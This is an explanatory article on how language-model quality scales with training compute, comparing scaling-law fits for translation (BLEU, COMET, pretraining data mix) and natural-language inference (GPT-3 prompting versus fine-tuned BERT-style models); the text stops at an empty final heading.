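# How compute-quality curves for language models differ by task, and whether scaling laws transfer between tasks

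## What is a compute-quality curve, and how is it measured?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a text. Training sets the network's parameters, the numbers that determine its predictions, and takes an enormous amount of arithmetic. Researchers call this arithmetic compute and count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications. Models trained with more compute usually do better at translation, mathematics or programming, but the gain is larger on some tasks than on others. A compute-quality curve shows the gain for one task. It plots the task's score on the vertical axis against compute on the horizontal axis, almost always on a logarithmic scale where each step means ten times more compute. A scaling law is a formula fitted to such data, and people use it to estimate the loss or score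 at amounts of compute nobody has used yet.

A compute-quality curve means little unless its points come from models that differ only in scale. The models should share a training recipe (the architecture, the mixture of training text, the optimiser and its settings) and be tested in the same way. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) reports that Chinchilla, a DeepMind model, answered 16.6% of a set of factual questions correctly with no worked examples in the prompt, 31.5% with five and 35.5% with 64. The same model, with the same training compute, could therefore appear at three different heights on the plot.

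### Counting the compute

The usual estimate of training compute comes from Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. When a model with N parameters processes a token, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, so the forward pass costs about 2N FLOP. Learning from the token also needs a backward pass, which works out how to change each parameter and costs about twice as much again. That makes 6N per token, and for D training tokens:

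C = 6ND

Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, so C = 6ND = 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.4 × 10^12), or about 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP. When Hoffmann and colleagues counted the operations individually for models with 73 million to 6.8 billion parameters, their totals were close to the approximation, at 0.99 to 1.10 times 6ND.

Running a trained model needs only the forward pass, so inference takes roughly 2N FLOP per generated token. For Chinchilla that is 1.4 × 10^11 FLOP per token, and the model would have to write 4.2 trillion tokens before its inference compute equalled its training compute. This estimate leaves out the compute used to attend to earlier text, which grows with the length of that text. Kaplan and colleagues estimate that this share is small until the context approaches twelve times the model's internal width, which for Chinchilla would be about 98,000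 tokens. A user can raise inference compute without retraining the model, by letting it reason at greater length or by drawing more answers, so a single trained model has its own compute-quality curve.

### Pretraining loss and its power law

Training reduces a model's loss. The pretraining loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each actual next token, averaged over many tokens of held-out text. A token contributes 0.69 if the model gave it a probability of one half and 4.6 if the probability was one in a hundred, so lower is better. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss. A loss of 2 is a perplexity of about 7.4, which means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing at random among about seven options. On a standard set of Wikipedia articles, Chinchilla has a perplexity of 7.16, compared with 7.75 for Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model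 with four times as many parameters.

Kaplan and colleagues trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters on WebText2, a collection of web pages that Reddit users had linked to, and found that the loss follows power laws. It falls with parameter count N as N^−0.076 when data is ample, with dataset size D as D^−0.095 when the model is large and data is limited, and with compute C as C^−0.050 when compute is spent optimally. Each of these is a straight line on logarithmic axes, and the exponent gives its slope. The exponents are small, so doubling the parameters reduces the loss to 95% of its previous value, and using ten times the compute reduces it to 89%. The compute trend held across eight orders of magnitude, but as Kaplan and colleagues acknowledge, it can't hold forever, because text has some unpredictability that no model can remove.

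Hoffmann and colleagues built that floor into the formula. From more than 400 training runs they fitted

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where E is the loss of an ideal predictor, the second term is the penalty for having a finite model and the third is the penalty for training on a finite amount of text. Kaplan's laws implied that most of any extra compute should go into bigger models; Hoffmann's implied that parameters and tokens should grow in equal proportion. Chinchilla was the test of this. It used the same compute as Gopher with a quarter of the parameters and over four times the data, and it came out clearly ahead. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues, in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, later traced the disagreement to three details of Kaplan's set-up (the uncounted cost of the last layer, the length of the warm-up phase and optimiser settings that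 needed tuning at each scale) and got close agreement with Hoffmann once they had corrected them. Hoffmann's published constants were off as well, partly from rounding and partly because the fitting routine had stopped too early. The corrected fit by Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, has E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.348 and β = 0.366.

Putting Chinchilla's size and data into the corrected formula gives a loss of about 1.97, of which 1.82 is a floor that scaling can't reduce. Ten times the compute, split evenly between parameters and tokens, would lower the loss to about 1.92. The formula can't be used to judge how much that drop would matter for a particular task, because it only describes next-token prediction on one kind of text. Even its loss predictions may not hold outside the conditions in which it was fitted. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026),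 a text on the theory of deep learning, treats the power law as an empirical model whose slope can change from one experimental regime to another.

Kaplan's group also tested their models on books, Wikipedia and a general web crawl, where the loss fell with nearly the same exponent as on WebText2, but from a slightly higher level. This is still next-token prediction, and the paper leaves open whether a lower loss means better performance on language tasks. According to *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), loss can be an imperfect proxy for such performance, which is why Hoffmann's group also checked its conclusions on tasks. Chinchilla had a lower loss than Gopher on all 19 kinds of text in a large test collection, but it did not do better on every task. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, it did better in 51 subjects, equally well in two and worse in four. One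 of the four was college mathematics, where it scored 32% to Gopher's 37%, though that test has only 100 questions, so the difference could well be noise. The results varied more on BIG-bench, a collection of more unusual tasks. Chinchilla scored 70.9% to Gopher's 32.5% at picking the odd one out, but 66.2% to Gopher's 83.1% at detecting dark humour.

### Scores on tasks

Researchers call a task on which they test a trained model a downstream task, and they score different tasks in different ways.

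Accuracy is the share of questions answered correctly. When the model picks from a list, its accuracy should be measured from the score expected by guessing, which is 25% on MMLU's four-option questions and a third on a three-way choice with evenly balanced labels. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, scored 43.9% on MMLU, which is about 19 of the 75 percentage points between guessing and a perfect score. Exact match is stricter because the model has to write the answer itself, and the answer counts only if it matches the reference. Guessing scores close to zero, and a nearly correct answer earns no credit.

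Translation needs a metric that gives partial credit, since a sentence has many good translations. The usual choice has been BLEU, which Papineni, Roukos and colleagues introduced in *BLEU* (2002). It compares a machine's output with one or more human reference translations and computes the share of the output's single words, and of its two-, three- and four-word sequences, that also occur in the references. A word earns credit no more often than it appears in any one reference, so an output can't score well by repeating "the". The score is the geometric mean of the four shares, multiplied by a penalty of e^(1 − r/c) if the output is shorter than the reference, where r is the reference length and c is the output length. It runs from 0 to 1, though most people multiply it by 100.

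If the only reference is "the cat is on the mat", the output "a cat is on the mat" matches on 5 of 6 single words, 4 of 5 pairs, 3 of 4 triples and 2 of 3 quadruples. The product of those fractions is one third, and its fourth root is 0.76, which gives a BLEU of 76. The output "the cat sat on the mat" also differs by one word, but that word is in every four-word sequence, so BLEU is 0. These effects mostly average out over hundreds of sentences, which is why BLEU is meant for whole test sets. A human translator in the original study scored 34.7 against four references and 25.7 against two, so a BLEU of 35 doesn't mean 35% of human quality, and scores from test sets with different numbers of references aren't comparable.

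BLEU works badly for computer code, where two programs can look alike and only one of them run. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, found that incorrect programs often had higher BLEU scores than correct ones. They used pass@k instead, the chance that at least one of k sampled programs passes all of a problem's tests. To estimate it they drew n samples per problem (200 in their case), counted the c that passed, and computed

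pass@k = 1 − (n−c choose k) / (n choose k)

averaged over the problems. The fraction is the share of all possible k-sized draws that contain no working program. One of their example problems had a success rate of 0.005 per attempt. With a hundred attempts the chance of at least one success is about 39%. Across their 164 problems, the largest version of their model, Codex, solved 28.8% with one sample each and 70.2% with a hundred. The second figure costs a hundred times the inference compute, and it assumes that somebody has tests with which to find the program that works.

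### Why accuracy bends while loss glides

Loss has a lower limit but no upper limit that matters in practice, and it falls slightly whenever the model's probabilities improve. Accuracy is limited at both ends and measures only whether answers are right, which is enough to make its curve tend to be S-shaped.

If a correct answer is ten tokens long and exact match requires all ten, the probability that the model writes it is e^(−10ℓ), where ℓ is the average loss per token on that answer. If ℓ follows a power law in compute with no floor, each halving of ℓ requires multiplying compute by the same factor, so successive halvings are evenly spaced on a logarithmic compute axis. As ℓ falls from 0.8 to 0.4, 0.2, 0.1, 0.05 and 0.025, the probability of a correct answer rises from 0.03% to 1.8%, 14%, 37%, 61% and 78%. It rises slowly at first, then faster, then slowly again, even though the loss falls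 smoothly throughout. Multiple-choice accuracy bends for a related reason. It stays near chance until the model begins to rank the right option above the wrong ones on a good number of questions, and it levels off near the top because the remaining questions are the hardest ones or have incorrect official answers.

Within one family of models, Chen and colleagues found that the loss on held-out Python code fell as a smooth power law in model size, with an exponent of 0.13, while pass@1 and pass@100 followed S-shaped curves when plotted against the logarithm of size. Each model trained on 100 billion tokens of code, so size is a fairly good proxy for compute in these results.

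Few experiments cover a wide enough range of compute to show the whole S-shaped curve. A study that spans a factor of a hundred in compute may show only the flat lower end, or a middle stretch that looks straight. This is one reason researchers disagree about what to fit. Some fit a power law directly to accuracy, while others use two-stage prediction, which estimates a loss from compute and then the score from that loss.

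### Two questions, and four ways to differ

A law fitted on one task can predict another even when the two tasks have different curves. Kaplan's losses on books and on web pages differed, but the gap hardly changed with scale, so one measurement on books would have been enough to adapt the web-page law to books. Two other curves might match at every compute budget tested so far and diverge at the next, where a law fitted on one would no longer predict the other.

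Curves can differ in height, slope or shape. A difference in height is the mildest, as with Kaplan's books, and means that one task scores higher than another by about the same amount at every budget. A difference in slope means that ten times the compute improves the score more on one task than on the other, and a forecaster then needs measurements of the second task at two or more scales to correct for it. Slopes can be compared only when the tasks are scored in comparable units, which points of BLEU and points of accuracy are not. When curves differ in shape, as the loss and the pass rate of Codex do, shifting or stretching a straight line can't turn one into the other.

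Finally, tasks differ in the compute at which improvement starts. Gopher scored 81.8% on MMLU's high-school psychology questions but 23.7% on high-school mathematics, slightly below chance. Scores at compute levels below that point are almost no help in predicting later ones. A difference in starting point is also easy to mistake for a difference in slope. If two tasks follow the same S-shaped curve but one needs a hundred times as much compute to reach each score, one will look steep and the other flat over a narrow range of budgets.

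## How does translation quality change with training compute?

Researchers have scored translations automatically since BLEU appeared in 2002, so there are more compute-quality curves for translation than for most tasks. BLEU usually rises with compute, but once a model translates a language reasonably well, each further tenfold increase in compute tends to add less than the one before. How steeply BLEU rises varies a great deal with the languages, the direction of translation, how much translated text the model trained on, and whether the reference texts are original writing or translations.

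### Models trained only to translate

In 2021 two groups fitted scaling laws to models that only translated. Both used the encoder-decoder design, in which one half of the network (the encoder) processes the source sentence and the other half (the decoder) generates the translation token by token. Their loss, also called cross-entropy, works like pretraining loss, except that the model predicts the tokens of a reference translation given the source sentence.

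Gordon, Duh and Kaplan (2021), in *Data and Parameter Scaling Laws for Neural Machine Translation*, trained small models, with 393,000 to 56 million parameters, to translate German, Russian and Chinese into English. For each language they had 28 to 51 million sentence pairs, and they trained on the full set, a random half, a quarter and so on down to about 0.1%. A formula from Kaplan's earlier work on ordinary text fitted the losses well:

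L(N, D) = [(N_C/N)^(α_N/α_D) + D_C/D]^α_D

N_C and D_C are constants. If the model is big enough, the first term vanishes and the loss falls as D^−α_D. The exponents were similar for the three languages, 0.11 to 0.13 for parameters and 0.35 to 0.43 for data. The data exponents are about four times as large as Kaplan's for ordinary text, while the parameter exponents differ less. Doubling the translated text reduces the loss of a data-limited model by 22 to 26%, compared with about 6% for doubling ordinary text. When Gordon and colleagues estimated the exponents using only models trained on 3 to 6% of the data, the results were within 0.03 of these values, which is encouraging for extrapolating from small runs.

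BLEU rose exponentially as the loss fell:

BLEU ≈ C·e^(−kL)

This makes BLEU proportional to (1/perplexity)^k, which has some intuition behind it, since one over the perplexity is roughly the chance of producing the right next word. Combining the two formulas, for a model limited only by data, gives

BLEU(D) = C·e^(−k(D_C/D)^α_D)

which levels off at C. The constants are the difficulty. Both C and k can differ between language pairs, C also changes with the way the text is split into tokens, and the relationship becomes noisy below a BLEU of about 15. Gordon and colleagues used it anyway to estimate the value of hiring translators for Tagalog and Swahili, each with under 50,000 sentence pairs. They projected that about $60,000 would roughly double either dataset and add 10 to 15 BLEU, and warned that the noise at this scale limits how far anyone should trust the figure.

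In *Scaling Laws for Neural Machine Translation*, Ghorbani, Firat and colleagues (2021) worked at a larger scale, training models of up to 3.5 billion parameters on 2.2 billion English-German sentence pairs, enough that data was not the bottleneck. They trained every model for the same number of steps with the same batch size, so compute grew roughly in proportion to model size, and their curves over model size can be read as curves over compute.

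They found that the total number of parameters didn't predict the loss, because a parameter in the decoder was worth more than one in the encoder. Their law treats the two separately:

L(N_e, N_d) = α·(M_e/N_e)^p_e · (M_d/N_d)^p_d + L∞

N_e and N_d are the numbers of parameters in the encoder and decoder, M_e and M_d are the corresponding numbers for a baseline model with six layers in each, and L∞ is the floor on the loss. The decoder's exponent p_d was larger than the encoder's exponent p_e on every test set. The best split of a parameter budget between encoder and decoder is in the ratio p_e to p_d, though giving both the same number of layers did almost as well. The law was fitted on models in which only the encoder or only the decoder grew, and it explained 99.8% of the variation in loss among models in which both grew together, some of them much larger.

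### Which side did a person write first?

A translation test set consists of sentence pairs, usually an original sentence and its translation. For English to German, a source-original set pairs original English sentences with German reference translations, while in a target-original set the German was written first and then translated into English. The distinction matters because translated text tends to be simpler and more uniform than original writing, which makes it easier to predict.

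The scaling exponents depended on whether the test text was originally written in the source language or the target language. Ghorbani and colleagues estimated that a model had to be 2.5 times the size of the baseline (about 270 million parameters) to get within 0.05 of the loss floor on all source-original test sets, and 11 times the size to do so on all target-original sets. Because the number of training tokens was fixed, compute had to grow by roughly the same multiples. Changing the test text therefore altered the slope of the translation curve, even when the languages and subject matter stayed the same, whereas for Kaplan's models it had mostly altered the curve's height.

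BLEU also differed between the two kinds of test set. On target-original sets, it rose as the loss fell, following a power law, BLEU = c·L^−p. Over a narrow range of losses, this is hard to distinguish from Gordon's exponential. On source-original sets, the loss also kept falling as models grew, but BLEU got worse beyond a certain size. The larger models had lower BLEU throughout training, so overtraining doesn't explain the decline.

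To check whether the pattern was specific to BLEU, Ghorbani's group rescored the translations with BLEURT, a neural network trained to imitate human ratings, and saw the same pattern. That doesn't quite settle whether the translations got worse. BLEURT uses the same reference translation as BLEU, so a large model that writes more natural German than the translator did could lose points on both. The group also kept the settings of beam search, the procedure that picks the final translation from several candidates, at values tuned for the baseline model. The study didn't include human ratings, which would have helped answer the question.

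Two further results make it harder to predict BLEU from the loss or from compute. At the same loss, models with a bigger encoder produced better translations than models with a bigger decoder, so BLEU depends on more than the loss. Scaling also stopped helping when the training data was machine-translated. Ghorbani's group used a 380-million-parameter model to translate German web pages into English, then trained new models on the resulting pairs. Test loss improved as the new models grew to about 400 million parameters, then got worse. They suspect that the size of the translating model caused this limit, but they didn't test that.

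### Pretraining first, translation afterwards

Most translation models now start from a model pretrained on ordinary text. In *Scaling Laws for Downstream Task Performance of Large Language Models*, Isik, Ponomareva and colleagues (2024) studied how much this pretraining improves translation. They pretrained T5, an encoder-decoder model with 3 billion parameters, on web text in English, German, French or Romanian, or on a mixture of English and one other language. At intervals during pretraining, they fine-tuned a copy of the model, which means they trained it further on a smaller set of translated sentences. They then measured how well each copy translated from English into German, French or Romanian, using BLEU and COMET. COMET is a neural network trained on human ratings, and it reads the source sentence, the output and the reference translation.

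When the pretraining text included both languages in equal parts, the scores followed a log law:

f(D_p) = (log(A·D_p^α))^β

D_p is the number of pretraining tokens, and A, α and β are constants to fit. Since log(A·D_p^α) = log A + α·log D_p, the formula is a linear function of log D_p, raised to the power β. If β is 1, every tenfold increase in data adds the same number of points, and if β is below 1, each tenfold increase adds fewer points than the last.

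For English to German with 6 million tokens of fine-tuning data, the fitted values are log A = −180.75, α = 9.00 and β = 0.75. The natural logarithm of 10 billion is 23.03, so 10 billion tokens of pretraining give

(−180.75 + 9.00 × 23.03)^0.75 = 26.5^0.75 ≈ 11.7 BLEU

At 100 billion tokens, the bracketed term grows to 47.2 and BLEU rises 6.3 points to 18.0. Another tenfold increase in tokens would add about 5.7 points, but that is an extrapolation, since the longest runs used about 131 billion tokens.

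The gain from more pretraining depends heavily on the amount of translated text. For the same model and pair of languages, going from 10 to 100 billion pretraining tokens raises BLEU from about 15 to 20 with 31 million tokens of translated text, but the fitted curve rises only from about 30 to 32 with 3 billion. Isik and colleagues conclude that pretraining adds little or nothing once there is that much translated text.

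The curve predicts well, but its coefficients mean little on their own. Isik's group fitted three coefficients to results from the four smallest amounts of pretraining and checked the curve against results from larger amounts. With so few points, very different coefficients can produce almost the same curve. The fitted α ranges from 0.00003 to 4 × 10^14 across their experiments, so comparing it between language pairs would be a mistake.

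These results vary the amount of pretraining data while keeping model size fixed, so pretraining compute rises in proportion to the number of tokens. By the rule C = 6ND, going from 10 to 100 billion tokens raises pretraining compute from about 1.8 × 10^20 to 1.8 × 10^21 FLOP. The rule somewhat overstates compute for an encoder-decoder model, because each token passes through only part of the network. Fine-tuning took another 5 to 7 hours, compared with 15 to 20 for the longest pretraining run. It therefore accounts for most of the total compute at the low end of the curve, and a tenfold increase in pretraining raises the total by much less than tenfold.

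The measured curve also holds model size fixed, whereas someone with ten times the compute would normally train a bigger model too. Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter implies about 60 billion training tokens for the 3-billion-parameter T5 model. If that ratio holds here, T5 was too large for its data at the low end and too small at the high end, which makes the measured curve steeper at first and flatter later than one in which model and data grow together. The log law is therefore not an estimate of the best BLEU achievable with a given amount of compute.

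### When more pretraining makes translations worse

To describe how well pretraining data suit a language pair, Isik and colleagues defined a translation alignment score:

alignment = P_s·P_t + 0.7·P_s + 0.8·P_t

P_s and P_t are the shares of the source and target language in the pretraining text. An even mixture of the two scores 0.25 + 0.35 + 0.40 = 1. Text in the source language alone scores 0.7, text in the target language alone 0.8, and text in neither scores 0. Isik's group chose the weights, which slightly favour the target language. This fits the results. For both German and French, pretraining on the target language alone worked almost as well as the even mixture, and pretraining on English alone was clearly worse. The group think the target language matters more because the model has to write in it.

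In English-to-French translation, when the pretraining text was only English, only German or only Romanian and the fine-tuning set was small, BLEU followed the log law for a while, then fluctuated or fell as pretraining continued. COMET did the same, but cross-entropy kept falling along a smooth power law. This cross-entropy was measured on the French translations themselves, so even the loss on the translation task didn't track translation quality. Someone who used that loss to choose pretraining data would have kept adding English text that was making the translations worse.

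BLEU fell because the outputs shared fewer words and phrases with the references. The length penalty played no part, since the outputs were long enough throughout. The alignment score doesn't explain when the law fails. English-only text scores 0.7, but the law broke for French, while French-only and Romanian-only text score 0 for English to German, but the law held there. The match between data and task evidently matters, but the share of each language is too crude a measure of it. Isik's group recommends fitting the law to a few early checkpoints and treating a bad fit as a warning about the data.

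### General models and the gap between languages

GPT-3 was not trained specifically for translation, and more than 90% of its training text was English. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020) reports that, with examples in the prompt, GPT-3 scored 39.5 BLEU from Romanian into English but only 21.0 from English into Romanian. Scores rose with model size in all six translation directions tested.

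The lopsidedness is still there. Shang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Model and Data for Multilingual Machine Translation*, tested open general models on 46 languages with eight examples in each prompt. They used spBLEU, a version of BLEU that splits every language into word pieces in the same way, so that it also works for languages written without spaces between words. These are their scores for Qwen3, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba:

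| Parameters | English to German | Burmese to English | English to Burmese |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 19.3 | 1.4 | 0.2 |
| 1.7 billion | 29.7 | 5.7 | 0.8 |
| 4 billion | 36.5 | 14.3 | 2.5 |
| 8 billion | 40.4 | 20.3 | 7.7 |
| 14 billion | 42.1 | 24.9 | 12.4 |

If all five models trained on the same number of tokens, training compute is proportional to model size. Doubling the size adds about 7 points for German among the smallest models and 2 among the largest, while the gain for English to Burmese rises from 0.4 points to nearly 6. Which language benefits more from scale therefore depends on model size. The figures would fit two S-shaped curves with different starting points, with German near its upper bend and Burmese just past its lower one. The largest model still scores lower on Burmese than the smallest does on German, even though the smallest has less than a twentieth of the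 parameters. Results for Khmer and Lao are much like those for Burmese.

TranslateGemma, a set of translation models from Google, shows the same pattern at larger sizes. *Reference-Free Post-Training of Open Large Language Models for Multilingual Machine Translation* (2026) reports two quality scores for these models. The first score rises from 82.9 with 4 billion parameters to 87.1 with 27 billion for English to Arabic, and from 39.4 to 77.9 for English to Azerbaijani.

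Part of the gap comes from scarce data. *ATLAS* (2025), a study of scaling laws for multilingual pretraining, notes that even for Hindi, Hebrew and Swahili it can be hard to train for long without repeating text, which brings diminishing returns. Extra compute therefore adds less new text to training in these languages than in English. Another part comes from how models split text into tokens. Shang and colleagues found that Qwen's tokenizer needs 8.9 times as many tokens for a Burmese sentence as for the same sentence in English, compared with 1.6 times for German. Qwen therefore needs more than five times as much compute to write a sentence in Burmese as in German. Google's Gemma 3 needs only 2.4 times as many tokens for Burmese as for English, so a better tokenizer can shrink this part of the gap.

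Models find it easier to read a rare language than to write it, as the two Burmese columns suggest. *Omnilingual MT* (Alastruey, Bafna and colleagues, 2026), a Meta project covering 1,600 languages, found on a much wider scale that general models could often interpret a poorly supported language, but when asked to translate into it, they produced text that bore little resemblance to it. Longer prompts may not make up for the missing training. *Beyond Many-Shot Translation* (Salim, Carlin and colleagues, 2026) put up to thousands of examples into the prompt for Javanese and Sundanese, and the gains soon levelled off.

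Training aimed at translation improves translation quality far more than general training does. The models in *Omnilingual MT*, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, matched or beat a general model with 70 billion. Shang and colleagues trained the Gemma 3 models on up to 3 billion extra tokens per language, mostly translated sentences where these were available, and then fine-tuned them. Their 1-billion-parameter model averaged 35.1 spBLEU from English into the other languages, compared with 19.9 for the unmodified Gemma 3 of the same size and 31.9 for the one with 4 billion parameters. The fine-tuning data included the development set of the same benchmark, which may inflate the result, but their 1-billion-parameter model also beat the unmodified 4-billion-parameter model on a second test set. The extra training used roughly 150 billion tokens, or 9 × 10^20 FLOP for the smallest model. Forecasts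 of translation quality based only on total compute will miss a difference this large.

### Where BLEU stops tracking quality

BLEU's dependence on the wording of the reference matters little when one system is much worse than another, but it can reverse the ranking of strong systems. In Shang and colleagues' tests of translation from English into the other languages, Google Translate scored 42.9 spBLEU, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 38.4, and NLLB, a translation model that Meta released in 2022, scored 38.1. On COMET, GPT-5 and Google Translate tied at 89.9, with NLLB two points behind. GPT-5 scored higher than Google Translate on two further metrics, which don't use the reference.

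The reversal also happens within one family. Gemma 3 with 12 billion parameters scored 38.3 spBLEU and 88.7 COMET. TranslateGemma, which is the same model after further training on translation, scored 31.1 and 89.1. Judged by BLEU, that training was a disaster. (The prompts differed, which may account for some of the drop.)

COMET and similar metrics are unreliable when translations are very bad. From English into Burmese, the smallest Qwen2.5 model scored 41.1 on COMET and one with 14 times as many parameters scored 37.2, although neither reached 1 point of spBLEU. These metrics can also overrate a model trained to score well on them. The *TranslateGemma Technical Report* (2026), from Google's translation research team, describes a training stage that rewarded the models for high scores on MetricX, another learned metric. TranslateGemma with 12 billion parameters then beat the original Gemma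 3 with 27 billion on both MetricX and COMET. But when professional translators marked the errors in ten language pairs, they found fewer or less serious errors in the larger Gemma 3's output for seven pairs, a tie for one, and an advantage for the smaller TranslateGemma in only two. When both models had 27 billion parameters, the translators preferred TranslateGemma in seven of the ten pairs.

The same ratings suggest that TranslateGemma's translations were still improving with scale after its COMET score had nearly levelled off, and that at least some of the flattening comes from the metric. Between 12 and 27 billion parameters, the COMET score rose only from 83.5 to 84.4. Over the ten language pairs the translators rated, the average error score fell by about a quarter, and for English to Serbian it fell from 15.8 to 8.7. The comparison is loose because the two evaluations used different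 texts and languages.

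## How does accuracy on natural-language inference change with training compute?

In natural-language inference (NLI), a model is given a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. In one item, the premise describes the Gold Coast, a casino for locals a mile west of the Las Vegas Strip, and the hypothesis is that it is budget-friendly. The correct answer is "neither", because the premise contains nothing about prices.

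How accuracy on natural-language inference changes with training compute depends heavily on whether developers prompt a general model or fine-tune it for the task. With prompting, accuracy can stay at chance level while compute grows a hundredfold, even as the same models get much better at translation. Accuracy starts rising at a far smaller scale, and then flattens, if developers fine-tune the model on thousands of labelled pairs.

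The casino item is from ANLI (Adversarial NLI), which has three rounds of questions that people wrote so that the best models of the time would get them wrong. The third round is the hardest. MNLI (Multi-Genre NLI) is an older and easier collection of sentence pairs from many kinds of writing. Both have three possible answers, so guessing gives an accuracy of about 33%. In RTE (Recognising Textual Entailment), the only choice is whether or not the hypothesis follows, so guessing gives about 50%.

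### GPT-3's flat curve

In the GPT-3 paper, Brown and colleagues tested the model at eight sizes. All eight models trained on 300 billion tokens from the same data mixture, so they differ mainly in scale. The prompts contained worked examples (50 for ANLI, 32 for RTE and 64 for translation), and the models were not fine-tuned.

| Parameters | Training compute (FLOP) | ANLI round 3 (%) | RTE (%) | German to English (BLEU) |
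|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 2.3 × 10^20 | 35.0 | 52.3 | 3.3 |
| 350 million | 6.4 × 10^20 | 34.4 | 48.4 | 22.7 |
| 760 million | 1.4 × 10^21 | 35.1 | 46.9 | 26.2 |
| 1.3 billion | 2.4 × 10^21 | 36.0 | 50.9 | 29.2 |
| 2.7 billion | 4.8 × 10^21 | 32.7 | 56.3 | 32.7 |
| 6.7 billion | 1.2 × 10^22 | 33.9 | 49.5 | 34.8 |
| 13 billion | 2.3 × 10^22 | 34.5 | 60.6 | 37.3 |
| 175 billion | 3.1 × 10^23 | 40.2 | 72.9 | 40.6 |

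Translation and accuracy on a set of trivia questions both improve with each larger model, with trivia accuracy rising from 7% to 71%. On round 3 of ANLI, only the largest model clearly beats chance. Guessing on the 1,200 questions would give an expected score of 33.3%, with a standard deviation of about 1.4 percentage points. The seven smaller models all score within two standard deviations of 33.3%, and the largest scores five standard deviations above it. The results from the seven smaller models were good reason to expect better translation from the next model, but no reason to expect better inference.

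The 40.2% score on round 3 of ANLI is unlikely to be luck, but it is fragile. The same model scored 36.8% on round 1 and 34.0% on round 2, so the only clear gain came on the round that should have been hardest. The gain also depended on having more than one worked example in the prompt. With one example the model scored 35.1% on round 3, and with none it scored 34.5%, both close to chance.

It is also unclear from the figures whether accuracy jumped or climbed gradually. Each of the first six steps in the table multiplies compute by less than three, but the last multiplies it by nearly 14, with no model in between. On RTE, the rise may have begun before that last step. Brown's group judged that only the largest model was convincingly better than chance, but the 13-billion-parameter model scored 60.6% on 277 questions, where guessing would usually score within 6 points of 50%.

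### Fine-tuned models start much earlier

BERT-Large, a Google model from 2018, has about 355 million parameters and took 5.3 × 10^20 FLOP to pretrain. After fine-tuning, it scored 71.7% on the RTE test set. The GPT-3 model nearest to it in size and compute scored 48.4% on the development set. The full GPT-3 used roughly 590 times as much training compute as BERT-Large but scored slightly lower on the test set, at 69.0%.

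Results on ANLI are similar. OpenCodePapers' *natural language inference on anli test*, an archive of leaderboard results, lists RoBERTa-Large, an improved version of BERT, at 72.4% on round 1. GPT-3 scored 36.8% on that round with 74 times as much training compute. The gap is smaller on round 3, where RoBERTa-Large scored 44.4% and GPT-3 scored 40.2%.

Fine-tuning may not explain the whole gap. BERT and RoBERTa are encoder-only models, which read a text in both directions at once, while GPT-3 reads from left to right. Brown et al. didn't fine-tune GPT-3, so their results can't separate the effect of fine-tuning from the effect of architecture.

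Ivgi, Carmon and Berant (2022), in *Scaling Laws Under the Microscope*, measured the fine-tuned curve itself. They pretrained models like BERT on Wikipedia, starting from about 10,000 parameters, and fine-tuned them on nine language-understanding tasks. For each task they fitted a power law to the error:

1 − score = a·N^−b

N is the number of parameters, and a and b are constants. They then used the law to predict the score of BERT-Base, which has 85 million parameters by their count and is more than ten times as large as any model in the fit. These are six of the nine tasks, where R² is the share of the variation in the results that the law explains:

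| Task | Fine-tuning examples | R² | Exponent b | Predicted score | Actual score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding answers in a passage (SQuAD 1.1) | 87,599 | 0.998 | 0.22 | 0.893 | 0.880 |
| Inference (MNLI) | 98,175 | 0.971 | 0.07 | 0.769 | 0.790 |
| Does this sentence contain the answer? (QNLI) | 104,743 | 0.965 | 0.14 | 0.917 | 0.905 |
| School reading exams (RACE) | 87,866 | 0.916 | 0.06 | 0.561 | 0.618 |
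| Paraphrase detection (MRPC) | 3,668 | 0.763 | 0.06 | 0.800 | 0.841 |
| Yes-or-no questions (BoolQ) | 9,427 | 0.749 | 0.03 | 0.708 | 0.715 |

The performance of fine-tuned models on natural-language inference therefore follows a scaling law quite well, even at sizes where a prompted model would be guessing. But the slope is shallow. With an exponent of 0.07, ten times as many parameters remove about 15% of the errors on MNLI, compared with 40% on SQuAD 1.1. Starting from 79% accuracy, the next tenfold increase would add 3 points, and halving the error would take about 20,000 times as many parameters. Given the uncertainty in the exponent, that last figure could be anywhere from about 2,000 to a million. The estimate also applies only to this recipe, in which the models saw a quarter of MNLI's training examples.

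A good fit and a good prediction don't always go together. BoolQ has the worst fit of the nine tasks, and its scores don't even rise consistently with size, yet the prediction was off by less than one point. Its curve is nearly flat, so almost any guess close to the previous scores would have done. (Always giving the more common answer scores 62%.)

Ivgi and colleagues suspect that whether a task follows a clean scaling law depends on how much fine-tuning data it has and how closely it resembles pretraining. Every task with fewer than 10,000 examples had an R² below 0.85. The tasks with the best fits can be rewritten as filling in a missing word, which is how BERT-style models learn during pretraining. RACE, a multiple-choice exam, fits less well despite its ample data. Both explanations are plausible but tentative, since they rest on only nine tasks.

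Even among fine-tuned models, only those with at least four layers did significantly better than chance on MRPC, which asks whether two sentences mean the same thing. Fine-tuning settings also affect the measured exponent. When Ivgi's group used the settings meant for BERT-Base on every model, the small models did worse than they could have, and the MNLI exponent came out at 0.10 instead of 0.07. Extrapolating from that steeper curve would overestimate the performance of larger models.

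### Better pretraining, worse fine-tuning

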